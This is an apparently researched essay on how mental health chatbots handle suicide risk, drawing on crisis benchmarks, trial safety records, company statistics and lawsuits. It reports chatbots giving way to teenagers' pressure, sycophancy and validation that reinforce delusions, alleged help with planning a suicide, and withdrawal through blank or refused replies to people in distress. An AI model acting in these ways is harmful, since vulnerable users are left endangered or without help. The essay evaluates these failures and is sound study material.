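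Differences between users could still explain a link between high ratings and recovery. Cooperative people with mild problems make any therapist look skilful, and they may also be more likely to recover. In the behavioural activation study, the two lowest-rated sessions were the ones where the user would not follow the plan. Researchers would therefore have to vary the chatbot's skill at random, for instance by giving half of the users steps chosen for somebody else, then rate the sessions and track users' symptoms.

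## Tests of crisis handling with simulated users

Trials usually exclude the people most at risk of suicide, so researchers test crisis handling with simulated users. A script or program simulates a person in danger, and clinicians or a judge model (a language model that scores transcripts) rate the chatbot's responses.

In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski sent 29 publicly available chatbots the same series of messages from a simulated user whose suicidal risk was rising. None met the researchers' criteria for an adequate response. Fifteen met a looser standard and 14 failed it, often because they gave no emergency number or missed the context. The study tested an older generation of products, so it is a poor guide to current models. Using a fixed script is also a weakness, because the next message is the same whatever the chatbot has just asked.

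### How a crisis benchmark works

Many newer tests have a second language model play the user, so that a good question can get an answer. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes one that deals only with suicide risk. It has four steps:

1. Clinicians check 100 descriptions of imaginary users. Thirty are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none, and they differ in age, history and how openly they talk about their thoughts.
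2. A language model plays each user in conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. It may leave early if it expects to learn nothing more of use.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and answers up to 35 narrow questions about it, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious faults.
4. The answers determine a rating on each of five dimensions: whether the chatbot detected possible risk, confirmed it by asking, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and kept to the limits of an AI. One serious fault is enough to put a dimension in the category "high potential for harm".

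If one of these users were the woman who found a home for her cat, a chatbot that congratulated her would fail on detection. One that noticed something was wrong and kindly gave her a helpline number would pass on detection but fail on confirmation, because it never asked whether she was thinking of suicide.

Most of these tests come from companies with an interest in the subject. Spring Health, which made VERA-MH, provides mental health care through employers, so a rubric that rewards sending people to human care suits its business, although suicide-prevention guidelines also recommend doing so. The British company Kivira Health partly funded *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026). One of the two lead authors is the company's chief technology officer, and the other is married to him. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) comes from Scale AI, which sells training data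 and evaluations to AI developers. Meta, whose models took the top three places, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes from Stanford University and Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models.

### Checking the judge and the simulated user

A benchmark's results depend on its judge, so researchers compare the judge's scores with clinicians'. Bentley, Belli and colleagues did this for an earlier version of VERA-MH in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Six clinicians, all Spring Health employees, rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the judge agreed with their majority at 0.81. The second figure can be higher because the majority rating of three clinicians is less erratic than any one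 clinician's.

The share of dangerous replies that the judge catches is a more useful figure for safety. The clinicians' majority gave 106 ratings of "high potential for harm". The four language models used as judges each caught between 77% and 85% of these.

Vowels and colleagues report that K-Bench's judge, GPT-4o, exactly matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items. This sounds better than 0.81, but it makes no correction for chance. The usual correction is:

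κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In DistressBench, clinicians agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a reply avoided moralising. But about 90% of replies met the criteria, and two people who said yes at random 90% of the time would agree on 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), so κ is only about 0.2. Rein and colleagues argue that κ is too harsh when almost every answer is the same, and they have a point, since the clinicians did agree most of the time. But when nearly all replies are good, high agreement doesn't show that a judge would notice the rare bad one. K-Bench's judge matched the consensus on 100% of items about supportive conversation, where nearly every model gets nearly full marks. Models differ on risk exploration, so the judge's 87% match there is more informative. Individual clinicians agreed with each other on 82% of those items.

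The same caution applies to SAFE-Teen, whose judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of 612 ratings. Most of these ratings concerned whether a criterion applied to the conversation. On the 58 where both the judge and the clinicians scored a reply, chance-corrected agreement was 0.66.

Researchers have done less to check the simulated users. Vowels and colleagues compared the language of their simulated users with that of real people in 50 conversations with the chatbot Amanda, and found substantial overlap. But the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded people at risk, so the comparison can't show whether simulated users disclose danger as real ones do. In the VERA-MH validation, clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at a median of 3 out of 5. Their judgments of how openly a user had talked about suicidal thoughts matched the simulator's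 instructions only 37% of the time.

### Risk exploration in K-Bench

K-Bench, published in September 2026, is the broadest of these comparisons. It covers 33 models in 125 configurations, each combining a model with specific standing instructions and a setting for how long it reasons. Each configuration had conversations of up to 20 turns with the same 200 simulated users, 160 of whom were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, often from several at once. The other 40 were not at risk.

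| Dimension | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical judgement, including recognising risk | 99.8 | 77.0 | 100.0 |
| Risk exploration | 79.9 | 22.1 | 93.1 |
| Ethical reasoning | 98.9 | 87.8 | 100.0 |
| Supportive conversation | 99.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Psychological knowledge | 98.3 | 75.1 | 100.0 |
| Cultural competence | 99.1 | 95.7 | 100.0 |
| Autonomy and boundaries | 99.4 | 90.3 | 100.0 |

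Risk exploration means asking follow-up questions to find out how serious a danger is, such as how immediate it is, what has happened before and what keeps the person safe. If the seven dimensions are weighted equally, risk exploration accounts for about four-fifths of the points the average configuration loses.

Vowels and colleagues also report a combined-risk score made up of clinical judgement and exploration. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 96.1, and IBM's small Granite 4.0 H Micro scored lowest, at 52.4. The combined score somewhat overstates the models' performance, because the clinical judgement part is nearly always close to 100. If the two parts count equally, as the averages suggest, Claude Fable 5 scored about 92 for exploration.

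The models did almost as well with users in imminent danger as with low-risk users, with average overall scores of 96.4 and 96.8. The overall score also fell by just half a point on average between users with one kind of risk and users with four. Giving models more time to reason did not help on average, and it lowered the combined-risk score in 21 of 30 comparisons.

Overall scores and combined-risk scores correlate at .88, which might suggest that models which are good in general are also safe. But the overall score contains the risk score. Suppose that the seven dimensions count equally, and that the two risk dimensions have no connection at all with the other five. If the combined-risk score varies v times as much between models as the average of the other five, then:

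correlation between overall and risk score = 2v ÷ √(4v² + 25)

With v = 4, this gives .85. The overlap alone could therefore produce most of the observed correlation, which makes the correlation very weak evidence about whether kindness and safety go together.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

DistressBench, from October 2026, tests how chatbots respond to suicide and self-harm in 718 conversations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side in advance. The user sends one message in 299 conversations and three in almost all the others. Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 criteria, which a language model drafted and a clinician rewrote and weighted by importance. Three judge models vote on whether the chatbot's final reply meets each criterion.

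The best of 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. Clinicians' replies met 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria as they wrote. The median model met 85% of the criteria for compassion and 82% of those for recognising the crisis. It met 70% of the criteria for resources, such as a suitable crisis service, and only 46% of those for de-escalation, meaning practical steps to reduce the person's distress.

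To see what happens after a model has noticed the danger, Rein and colleagues took only the conversations in which it had met every criterion for recognition, and counted how often it then missed a resource action:

recognition-action gap = 12,824 ÷ 36,337 = 35.3%

The best model still had a gap of 15.9%. A conversation counts toward the gap if the model misses even one specified action, so this is a much stricter measure than the share of suicidal users left without help. The chance of missing at least one action also grows with the length of the list. A model that meets each of two independent criteria 80% of the time will miss at least one in 36% of conversations (1 − 0.8²).

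Rein and colleagues therefore looked more closely at 200 of the conversations in the gap. The chatbot had offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. It had offered no route in 5.5%, and none adequate to the danger in 8%. The gap made up 35.3% of the conversations in which a model had fully recognised the crisis, so those with no route were about 2% of that total. That is still alarming in a product with millions of users, but it is a much smaller problem than a 35% failure rate. The usual fault was guidance that was incomplete or too general.

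A model that leaves something out of a reply may still be able to include it. In a further experiment, Rein and colleagues showed models one of their own replies that had failed a criterion, beside a reply that met it. The models could nearly always pick the reply that met the criterion when told what it was, but they usually preferred their own when asked only which message was better to send. Such cases accounted for 85% of the lost points. When the criterion concerned providing resources, the models explicitly defended leaving them out in 39% of their explanations.

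The models may have favored their own style. They chose the alternative 10% of the time when a clinician had written it and 34% of the time when another language model had. But part of the gap probably comes from different standards, and clinicians also disagree about these. In the VERA-MH validation, clinicians differed on 34% of the ratings for guiding users to human care, and sometimes one called a reply best practice while another called it dangerous. If a chatbot drops the subject after a user refuses to call a helpline, the user might feel either heard or abandoned.

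Mock and colleagues examined the same step between noticing and acting in simulated conversations with teenagers, using the reasoning that some chatbots record before they reply. The judge failed 66% of replies when the reasoning missed a risk, 58% when it identified the risk but didn't plan everything the rubric required, and 14% when it identified the risk and planned every required step. Noticing a danger was evidently of little use without a full plan, though planning may not account for the whole difference, because the cases in which a chatbot plans well may also be easier. In a few cases, the reasoning identified a danger but deliberately postponed a necessary step, almost always because the teenager had already refused help.

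### Why the same models look so different

The best models look nearly perfect on K-Bench but mediocre on DistressBench. The table shows seven models tested on both, so the gap isn't due to the choice of models. Of each model's K-Bench configurations with ordinary instructions, the table includes the one with the highest combined-risk score.

| Model | K-Bench overall | K-Bench combined risk | DistressBench |
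|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.6 | 96.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 95.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.0 | 94.6 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.6 | 94.3 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.0 | 87.9 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.0 | 86.5 | 68.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.0 | 81.3 | 41.2 |

The largest reason for the gap between the two benchmarks is probably how much of the conversation each one scores. In K-Bench, a model has up to 20 turns to ask its questions, and the judge leaves out items that the conversation never reached. A model that spends all its turns on a user's drinking loses no points for not making a safety plan if the judge considers it too early for one. DistressBench scores only the final reply, and a model loses points for whatever is missing from it. A chatbot that gives a crisis number in its first reply but not in its third and final one fails that criterion,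 even though the user can scroll up to find the number. When Rein and colleagues counted criteria met at any point in a conversation, an extra 13.5% passed. For a typical model in the longer conversations, that would close nearly half the gap.

K-Bench also gives half a mark for a partly adequate answer, while DistressBench gives none. K-Bench applies the same rubric to everyone, whereas a DistressBench criterion may require a particular service for a particular person. K-Bench's overall score also includes several things that almost every model does well. DistressBench has one odd criterion, a reminder that the chatbot is not a clinician, which the median model gives only 8% of the time. But leaving it out would raise no model's score by more than four points.

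Results from the same benchmark can look very different depending on how they are summarized. In DistressBench, the median model satisfied 71.4% of the weighted criteria but met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations. VERA-MH is closer to the second, stricter measure, because one serious omission decides the rating. Rein and colleagues cite a study by VERA-MH's developers and others in which none of ten general models scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding users to human care.

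Llama 4 Maverick is the most puzzling case, scoring 95 overall in K-Bench but meeting only 20% of DistressBench's criteria for recognising a crisis. K-Bench's users reveal more as they go on, so a model that misses the early signs can still recognise the crisis later. The DistressBench figure may also be too low, because the clinicians had not settled whether a reply must name the danger or may just act on it, and they agreed less on recognition than on any other dimension.

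K-Bench better reflects someone who keeps talking, while DistressBench better reflects someone who leaves after one to three messages. Both situations matter, but neither benchmark's total score directly measures care. Scoring one reply against a long list of criteria favours long replies, and Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, against 320 for the typical model. A statistical adjustment for length moves it from first place to seventh, although this probably overcorrects, since a safety plan requires some length. One of the judges was a Meta model, but bias from it does not seem to explain Muse Spark's lead, because a panel of three entirely different judges ranked the same five models at the top in the same order.

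### Indirect signs, pushback and gradual harm

The users in these benchmarks usually make their danger fairly clear eventually. SAFE-Teen, from November 2026, focuses more on hints. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a language model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, including recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Half of the conversations used ordinary settings, and the other half added a standing instruction with the information that the user was a teenager and a request to put safety first and discourage emotional dependence.

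The instruction lowered the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. These rates are high partly because a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario. Failures to discourage dependence fell from 54% to 15%, although many of the improved replies were only partly adequate. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%, and failures to respond properly to self-harm stayed near 75%. An instruction can apparently change how a chatbot presents itself much more easily than it can improve the chatbot's detection of risk.

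The chatbots' saved reasoning suggests why. When a teenager's first message contained a warning sign, the sign was missing from the reasoning only 1% of the time, but in 30% of cases it appeared without being connected with any danger. This is a failure of understanding in the behavioural sense, and the woman's chatbot made the same mistake with the cat.

SAFE-Teen also comes close to a paired test of whether a chatbot responds to the facts. At a chosen point, Mock and colleagues copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. In one copy, for example, the teenager accepts a suggestion to talk to an adult, and in another the teenager declines it. Under ordinary settings, declining outside help raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 percentage points. When a teenager objected to a limit the chatbot had set, the chatbot became about 12 percentage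 points more likely to offer a mental health diagnosis or help with substance misuse. The teenager's condition had not changed, so these chatbots were responding to the teenager's pressure.

A chatbot can do harm over a conversation even when each of its replies is defensible. For example, it might sympathise with a man who believes his neighbours are watching him, and after ten such replies he may be surer of it than before. Weilnhammer and colleagues designed an audit called SIM-VAIL, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, to detect this kind of harm. According to Vowels and colleagues, the audit put nine chatbots through conversations of up to ten turns with 30 kinds of simulated user, whose profiles were meant to bring out failures. Mock and colleagues cite the audit among studies suggesting that repeated validation can reinforce delusional beliefs. Because the profiles were adversarial,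 the audit's failure rates would not estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

Gradual harm is also hard to score. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to rate the safety of each reply in a conversation separately, but dropped the measure because agreement was barely better than chance (κ of about 0.03). They also published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers put sustained pressure on one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The testers recorded a violation in 18 of them, most often sycophancy during a crisis. Because the testers were trying to make the model fail, the results show that long conversations can go wrong, but not how often they do.

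### Models that withdraw

A chatbot can also fail by refusing to continue the conversation. If a safety test counts every refusal as a success, a model that refuses to talk to anyone in distress will get a perfect score, even though its refusals leave people with no one to talk to just after they have disclosed something frightening.

In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of its conversations. This happened in 34% of conversations about escalating agitation, the highest rate, and in less than 1% of those about planning suicide. Other Claude models accessed the same way answered nearly all of the same messages, so a general connection fault was not the cause. But Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter that blanked the replies belonged to the model's provider or to the service they used to access it, and people using the ordinary Claude app may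 never encounter it. The 7.5% is also an upper limit, because one blank reply tended to lead to another.

Fable 5 had the best combined-risk score in K-Bench. On DistressBench it scored 69.4, but blank replies lowered that score, which rises to 75.3 when only the conversations it answered are counted. Its successor, Fable 5.1, scored higher overall, at 71.6, but only because it answered more often. On the conversations both versions answered, Fable 5 scored 2.3 points higher.

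Less obvious forms of withdrawal are probably more common. A chatbot may recite a helpline number and decline to say more, or repeat the same safety question until the user gives up. VERA-MH's rubric penalizes repeated and unnecessary questions, and its developers found that many simulated users ended the conversation in apparent frustration. Tests that include people who are not at risk can also show whether a chatbot treats every sad message as an emergency, which would mean it is responding to the topic rather than the person.

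### Where warmth and safety come apart

Critics of mental health chatbots often claim that a warm manner hides unsafe handling. The clinicians' ratings in the VERA-MH validation support this for slightly older models (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro). Clinicians considered the chatbot's tone potentially harmful in only 2 of 270 ratings, but in 144 (53%) they gave the worst rating because the chatbot had failed to find out whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe.

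The gap is narrower in the best current models, but it is in the same direction. In DistressBench, several models met more than 85% of the criteria for compassion but less than half of those for de-escalation. The more worrying failure, in which a chatbot comforts someone without detecting that they are in danger, was less common than detecting the danger and doing too little about it.

Among the weakest configurations, warmth and safety do improve together. The configuration with the lowest overall score in K-Bench also had the lowest combined-risk score. When Vowels and colleagues instructed the same model to be a warm source of emotional support, to listen before offering suggestions and to ask brief, focused questions, its combined-risk score improved by 18 points. A model that can barely hold a conversation will neither comfort people nor find out what is wrong, and better instructions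 can help with both.

Among more capable models, the same instructions did not improve safety on average. The combined-risk score rose in 24 of 61 comparisons and fell in 37. The average change was +0.1 points, and it would have been about −0.2 without that one weak model. The instructions told models to let risk emerge in the conversation and not to screen for it, which may explain the small losses better than warmth does. These results give little evidence that warmth itself makes a capable model more dangerous in a crisis, although the sycophancy experiments are a reason to watch for it.

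Warmth is a poor guide to safety mainly because nearly every model now has it. In K-Bench, scores for supportive conversation averaged 99.8 across model configurations, while their scores for exploring risk ranged from 22 to 93. A kind reply is about equally likely from a model that explores risk well and from one that doesn't, so a user learns almost nothing from it about which kind they are using. A cold reply would be more informative, since it would suggest a model that is weak all round, but few users will ever get one.

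## Safety records from trials and from products in use

### Who takes part and who is watching

Simulated users can't come to harm, so evidence of actual harm has to come from trials, which include few people in danger, and from products already in use. The Therabot trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to a copy of its registration on Veeva, *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of generative chatbots built for mental health, five of which excluded people with suicidal thoughts. *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* covers 36 studies in which people used such tools, 35 of which recruited participants without a diagnosed mental disorder.

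Excluding suicidal people from trials is defensible, since an untested program might harm them, but anyone can download an app, including people a trial would exclude.

Dangerous situations can still arise in a trial that excludes some people at the start. Heinz and colleagues report that staff in the Therabot trial intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* adds that Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the laboratory behind Therabot, personally monitored all the messages, with the participants' consent. These checks came only after Therabot had replied, so users could read a bad reply before anyone corrected it.

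The 15 safety interventions were not necessarily failures by Therabot, because a user's message could be alarming enough to prompt one whatever the chatbot replied, but the 13 corrections count as errors. With an average of 260 messages from each of about 106 users, Therabot must have sent roughly 27,000 replies, so staff corrected about one in 2,100. Allowing for chance, the true rate could plausibly be between one in 1,200 and one in 4,000. This is a more useful figure than most trials provide, because somebody read every reply. If each correction concerned a different person, though, about one user in eight received a reply that staff felt they had to correct.

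The trial therefore measured Therabot and its staff together. The staff stepped in so rarely that the average fall in symptoms might have been about the same without them, but the safety record could have been very different, because they stepped in specifically when something might have gone wrong. Heinz told MedPath that no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health care.

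Olisaeloka and colleagues found that most of the 21 studies reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot, and they doubt that anyone could review every message outside a trial. If a million people used Therabot as much as the trial's participants did, they would receive about 9 million replies a day. Reviewing each reply for ten seconds would take more than 3,000 people working eight-hour days.

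It is cheaper to have software flag worrying messages and clinicians review only those. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a small study of this approach, in which 8% of participants set off at least one alert and none turned out to need a phone call. That was manageable in a pilot that excluded people with suicidal thoughts. At the same rate, a million users would give clinicians 80,000 people to check, and they still wouldn't see the messages of users the software had failed to flag.

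### How little an uneventful trial rules out

Suppose that none of the 106 people assigned to Therabot had suffered a serious failure. It would be natural to conclude that serious failures are very rare, but a trial of this size can't show that. In 1983, James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published a paper on this problem called *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* If each user has a probability p of suffering a serious failure, the chance that n users all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with an uneventful trial is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

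(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 106 users, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 106, or 2.8%.

| Users without a serious failure | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 42 (the median in the review of 36 studies) | 1 in 14 |
| 106 (the Therabot group) | 1 in 35 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A tool that harmed 1 in 10,000 users would harm 100 people in every million, and ruling out a higher rate would take a trial of 30,000 users in which nobody was harmed. This calculation assumes that someone would notice every case of harm and that future users will resemble the participants. Trials that exclude people at risk don't meet the second assumption.

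The sample size for crisis handling is the number of crises, which is even smaller than 106 because most participants never had one during the trial. If all 15 safety interventions had involved different people in real danger, and Therabot had responded well to every one, its true rate of mishandling crises could still have been as high as 18%.

A trial can therefore find a solid average benefit in a product that sometimes fails terribly. Suppose that a chatbot lowers depression scores by 3.7 points more than a waiting list, as Therabot did after eight weeks, but encourages one user in 1,000 (1,000 people in a million) to act on suicidal thoughts. A trial with 106 users would have a 90% chance of including no such person. If it did include one and that person's score rose by 20 points, the average benefit would shrink by only about 0.2 points, too little to worry anyone reading the main outcome.

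Doctors prescribe drugs that occasionally kill, because the drugs help many more people and the alternative is often worse. Chatbots could reasonably be judged the same way, but that requires knowing roughly how often they cause serious harm, and nobody does. The side effects of a drug also often come from the same chemical action as its benefits, so patients can't get the benefits without risking the side effects. By contrast, there is no obvious reason why a chatbot that comforts people would have to miss signs of suicidal intent. A failure that its makers could remove without giving up the benefit is harder to excuse, even if it is rare.

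### What trials record as harm

A trial that reports no harm is evidence of safety only if the researchers looked for harm, and many don't seem to have looked very hard. None of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed defined adverse events (roughly, anything bad that happens to a participant during the study, whatever its cause), and only two described a formal process for monitoring them. Those two were the Therabot trial and a trial of a generative version of Woebot. The Woebot trial recorded no serious harm and four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover.

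Without a shared definition of adverse events, papers can describe the safety of the same trial differently. Olisaeloka and colleagues count Therabot's inappropriate replies, which staff corrected, as adverse events. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of another chatbot, states that Heinz and colleagues noted no adverse events in the Therabot trial, and cites this as reassurance about its own results. Both descriptions may be defensible, since a reply that staff correct in time need not harm anyone. But someone who read only the second would not learn that staff had intervened 28 times.

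Gaps in safety reporting are older than generative AI. Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues found in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported on adverse events. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, a review of digital self-help for young people, found that 3 of 37 studies suggested there had been no adverse events without explaining how the researchers had checked.

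*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports a trial with better safety records. It asked participants in both groups to report any harm to their health, whether or not they blamed the program. In the group with the generative app, 37% of 322 people reported at least one such event, compared with 38% of 209 in the control group. The events included infections, anxiety and trouble at work, and none was serious by the international standard that the researchers used. The control group shows that many people have such events within a few weeks without using the generative app, so the 37% figure alone is not evidence that the app caused harm. However, the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. By a rough calculation, the app could have raised the share by up to 7 percentage points or lowered it by up to 10.

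*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of possible harms, covering 119 articles. It identifies 22 types of harm in 32 conceptual papers, ranging from false medical information to the grief of users whose chatbot suddenly shuts down. Privacy came up most often, in 13 papers, while 9 mentioned severe cases such as suicidality and psychosis. These figures count how many papers raised a concern, and Diel and colleagues stress that it is unclear how often the harms occur or how badly they affect people.

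The empirical studies that Diel and colleagues reviewed don't settle this either. Of the 29 on mental health support, 18 tested chatbots with written cases or benchmarks. These tests can show that a chatbot gives a bad reply, but not how the reply affects a real user, who might ignore it. The one survey among the 29 suggested that harmful content was uncommon for regular users. Diel and colleagues left out work on benefits and included articles that had not been peer reviewed, so, as they acknowledge, their review doesn't establish whether chatbots do more harm than good.

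### ChatGPT's users in crisis

Companies have the numbers that trials lack. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what percentage of ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts two of the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users, and the third can be converted the same way.

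| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The first row measures how many people bring suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, though people often quote it as a measure of harm done by ChatGPT. About one in 20 adults in the United States has serious thoughts of suicide each year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have a great many users with such thoughts.

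The estimates are also rough because software does the counting, and OpenAI explains that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases. If 0.10% of users truly showed explicit indicators, and the software caught 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.07% of everyone else, it would flag 0.15% of users, and nearly half of those flags would be mistakes. The true number of people in danger could just as well be higher than the estimate, because the first row counts only explicit indicators and would miss someone like the woman who found a home for her cat and put her papers in order.

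How ChatGPT responds to these 1.2 million people matters more for judging its competence, but the figures on this are less helpful. OpenAI estimated that, after an update to GPT-5, replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards 65% less often, but it did not give the rate itself. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both reductions of 65%. If each person received one such reply a week, 42,000 replies a week would still fall short in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

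OpenAI did publish an absolute figure for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated model met the company's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5 model. The remaining 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million, because the company chose conversations that were likely to go wrong. The improvement seems real, since clinicians who compared replies also found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. However, these clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the company's mental health tests, so the number of replies counted as bad depends partly on which clinicians judge them.

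In August 2026, Diel and colleagues were still using the October 2025 figures. ChatGPT's models have changed several times since then, so the percentages indicate the scale of the problem better than its present state.

### Crisis alerts in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested it and published their results in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, they prepared cases from 21 medical specialties, used the guidelines of 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each one was, and ran every case in 16 variations that changed details such as the patient's race or gender.

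ChatGPT Health was supposed to direct users at high risk of suicide to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. According to TechBriefly (2026), the alert appeared more reliably when users mentioned no specific method of self-harm than when they described a concrete plan. Girish Nadkarni, one of the senior researchers, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". Clinicians ask about plans because having one usually means greater danger.

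Missing alerts more often when a user has a plan is worse than missing them at random, because the lack of an alert then wrongly suggests lower risk. Judged by behaviour, this is a failure of understanding, since the response changed with the decisive fact but in the wrong direction. The test can't show how often this happened to real users, who may write differently from the cases the researchers prepared. A missing alert also doesn't prove that the rest of the reply was bad.

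The result is compatible with more favourable opinions of the same company's products. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* describes a meeting where panellists credited ChatGPT and Gemini with responding quickly to people who disclose distress and giving them reliable resources. A chatbot can do this well for most people who say they are in distress and still fail some of those with a plan. The panel also agreed that chatbots are probably harming people, but that nobody can measure how much.

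### Lawsuits over deaths

The most serious accusations against chatbots come from bereaved families. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. Character.AI runs an app for talking to fictional characters. Garcia alleged that one of these characters had drawn her son into an intense relationship and failed to respond properly when he spoke of suicide. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle her case and several others.

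In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his death. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against the company followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides.

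These are all still allegations and denials. A settlement ends a case without establishing what happened, and in August 2026 Diel and colleagues still described the claims in such lawsuits as unadjudicated.

If a chat log is authentic and complete, a case report can still show how a chatbot replied to a particular person in danger, which trials usually can't. A single log in which a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager to keep his plans secret would prove that a real product can fail this way and that the chatbot was incompetent on that occasion, even if the reply made no difference to what the teenager did. The log has to be complete because each side has reason to quote selectively. If OpenAI's count of 100 referrals is right, ChatGPT often gave the standard advice, but that doesn't excuse a dangerous reply at another time.

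No one can tell from a log how often such failures happen, or whether the person would have lived if the chatbot had replied differently. With a product this popular, it is a mistake to infer the second from the order of events, as people tend to do. At least 720,000 people die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are about a tenth of the world's population. At the average rate, about 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no influence on anyone. The real number could be quite different, because users are not typical of the world's population. But many families would find conversations with ChatGPT on a dead relative's phone in any case, and some would be about suicide.

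Diel and colleagues describe a study that followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, while dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. In a randomised trial of 981 people, those who chose to use a chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the conditions researchers assigned made no significant difference. People in trouble evidently seek out chatbots, which would produce an association between use and suffering even if chatbots were harmless. Chatbots may still harm some people, and a study of ordinary adolescents could easily miss a severe effect on a few.

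Collecting more cases doesn't show how often harm occurs. Futurism's *Harm Induction* reports on a search by Allen Frances and Luciana Ramos, who looked for terms such as "AI therapy incidents" and found 27 chatbots associated with serious mental health harms. Such a search is bound to find incidents, and a popular product will have more of them than an obscure one of the same quality. The cases are useful for deciding what to test, but ranking products by them would require knowing how many people used each one and how carefully anyone looked for harm.

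### Accounts of lives saved

Some users also credit chatbots with keeping them alive. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty said, without being asked about it directly, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) interviewed 19 people who used generative chatbots for their mental health, and participants described better relationships and healing from trauma and loss.

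These accounts deserve the same treatment as the lawsuits, because it would be unreasonable to believe every report of harm while dismissing every report of rescue. The students' accounts make it plausible that a chatbot can help somebody through a suicidal crisis. Someone who read a complete log might even find that the chatbot did what a skilled listener would have done. But most people who consider suicide don't attempt it, and acute crises often pass, so some of the 30 students would have survived the night without Replika. Neither the students nor the bereaved parents can know what would have happened without the chatbot.

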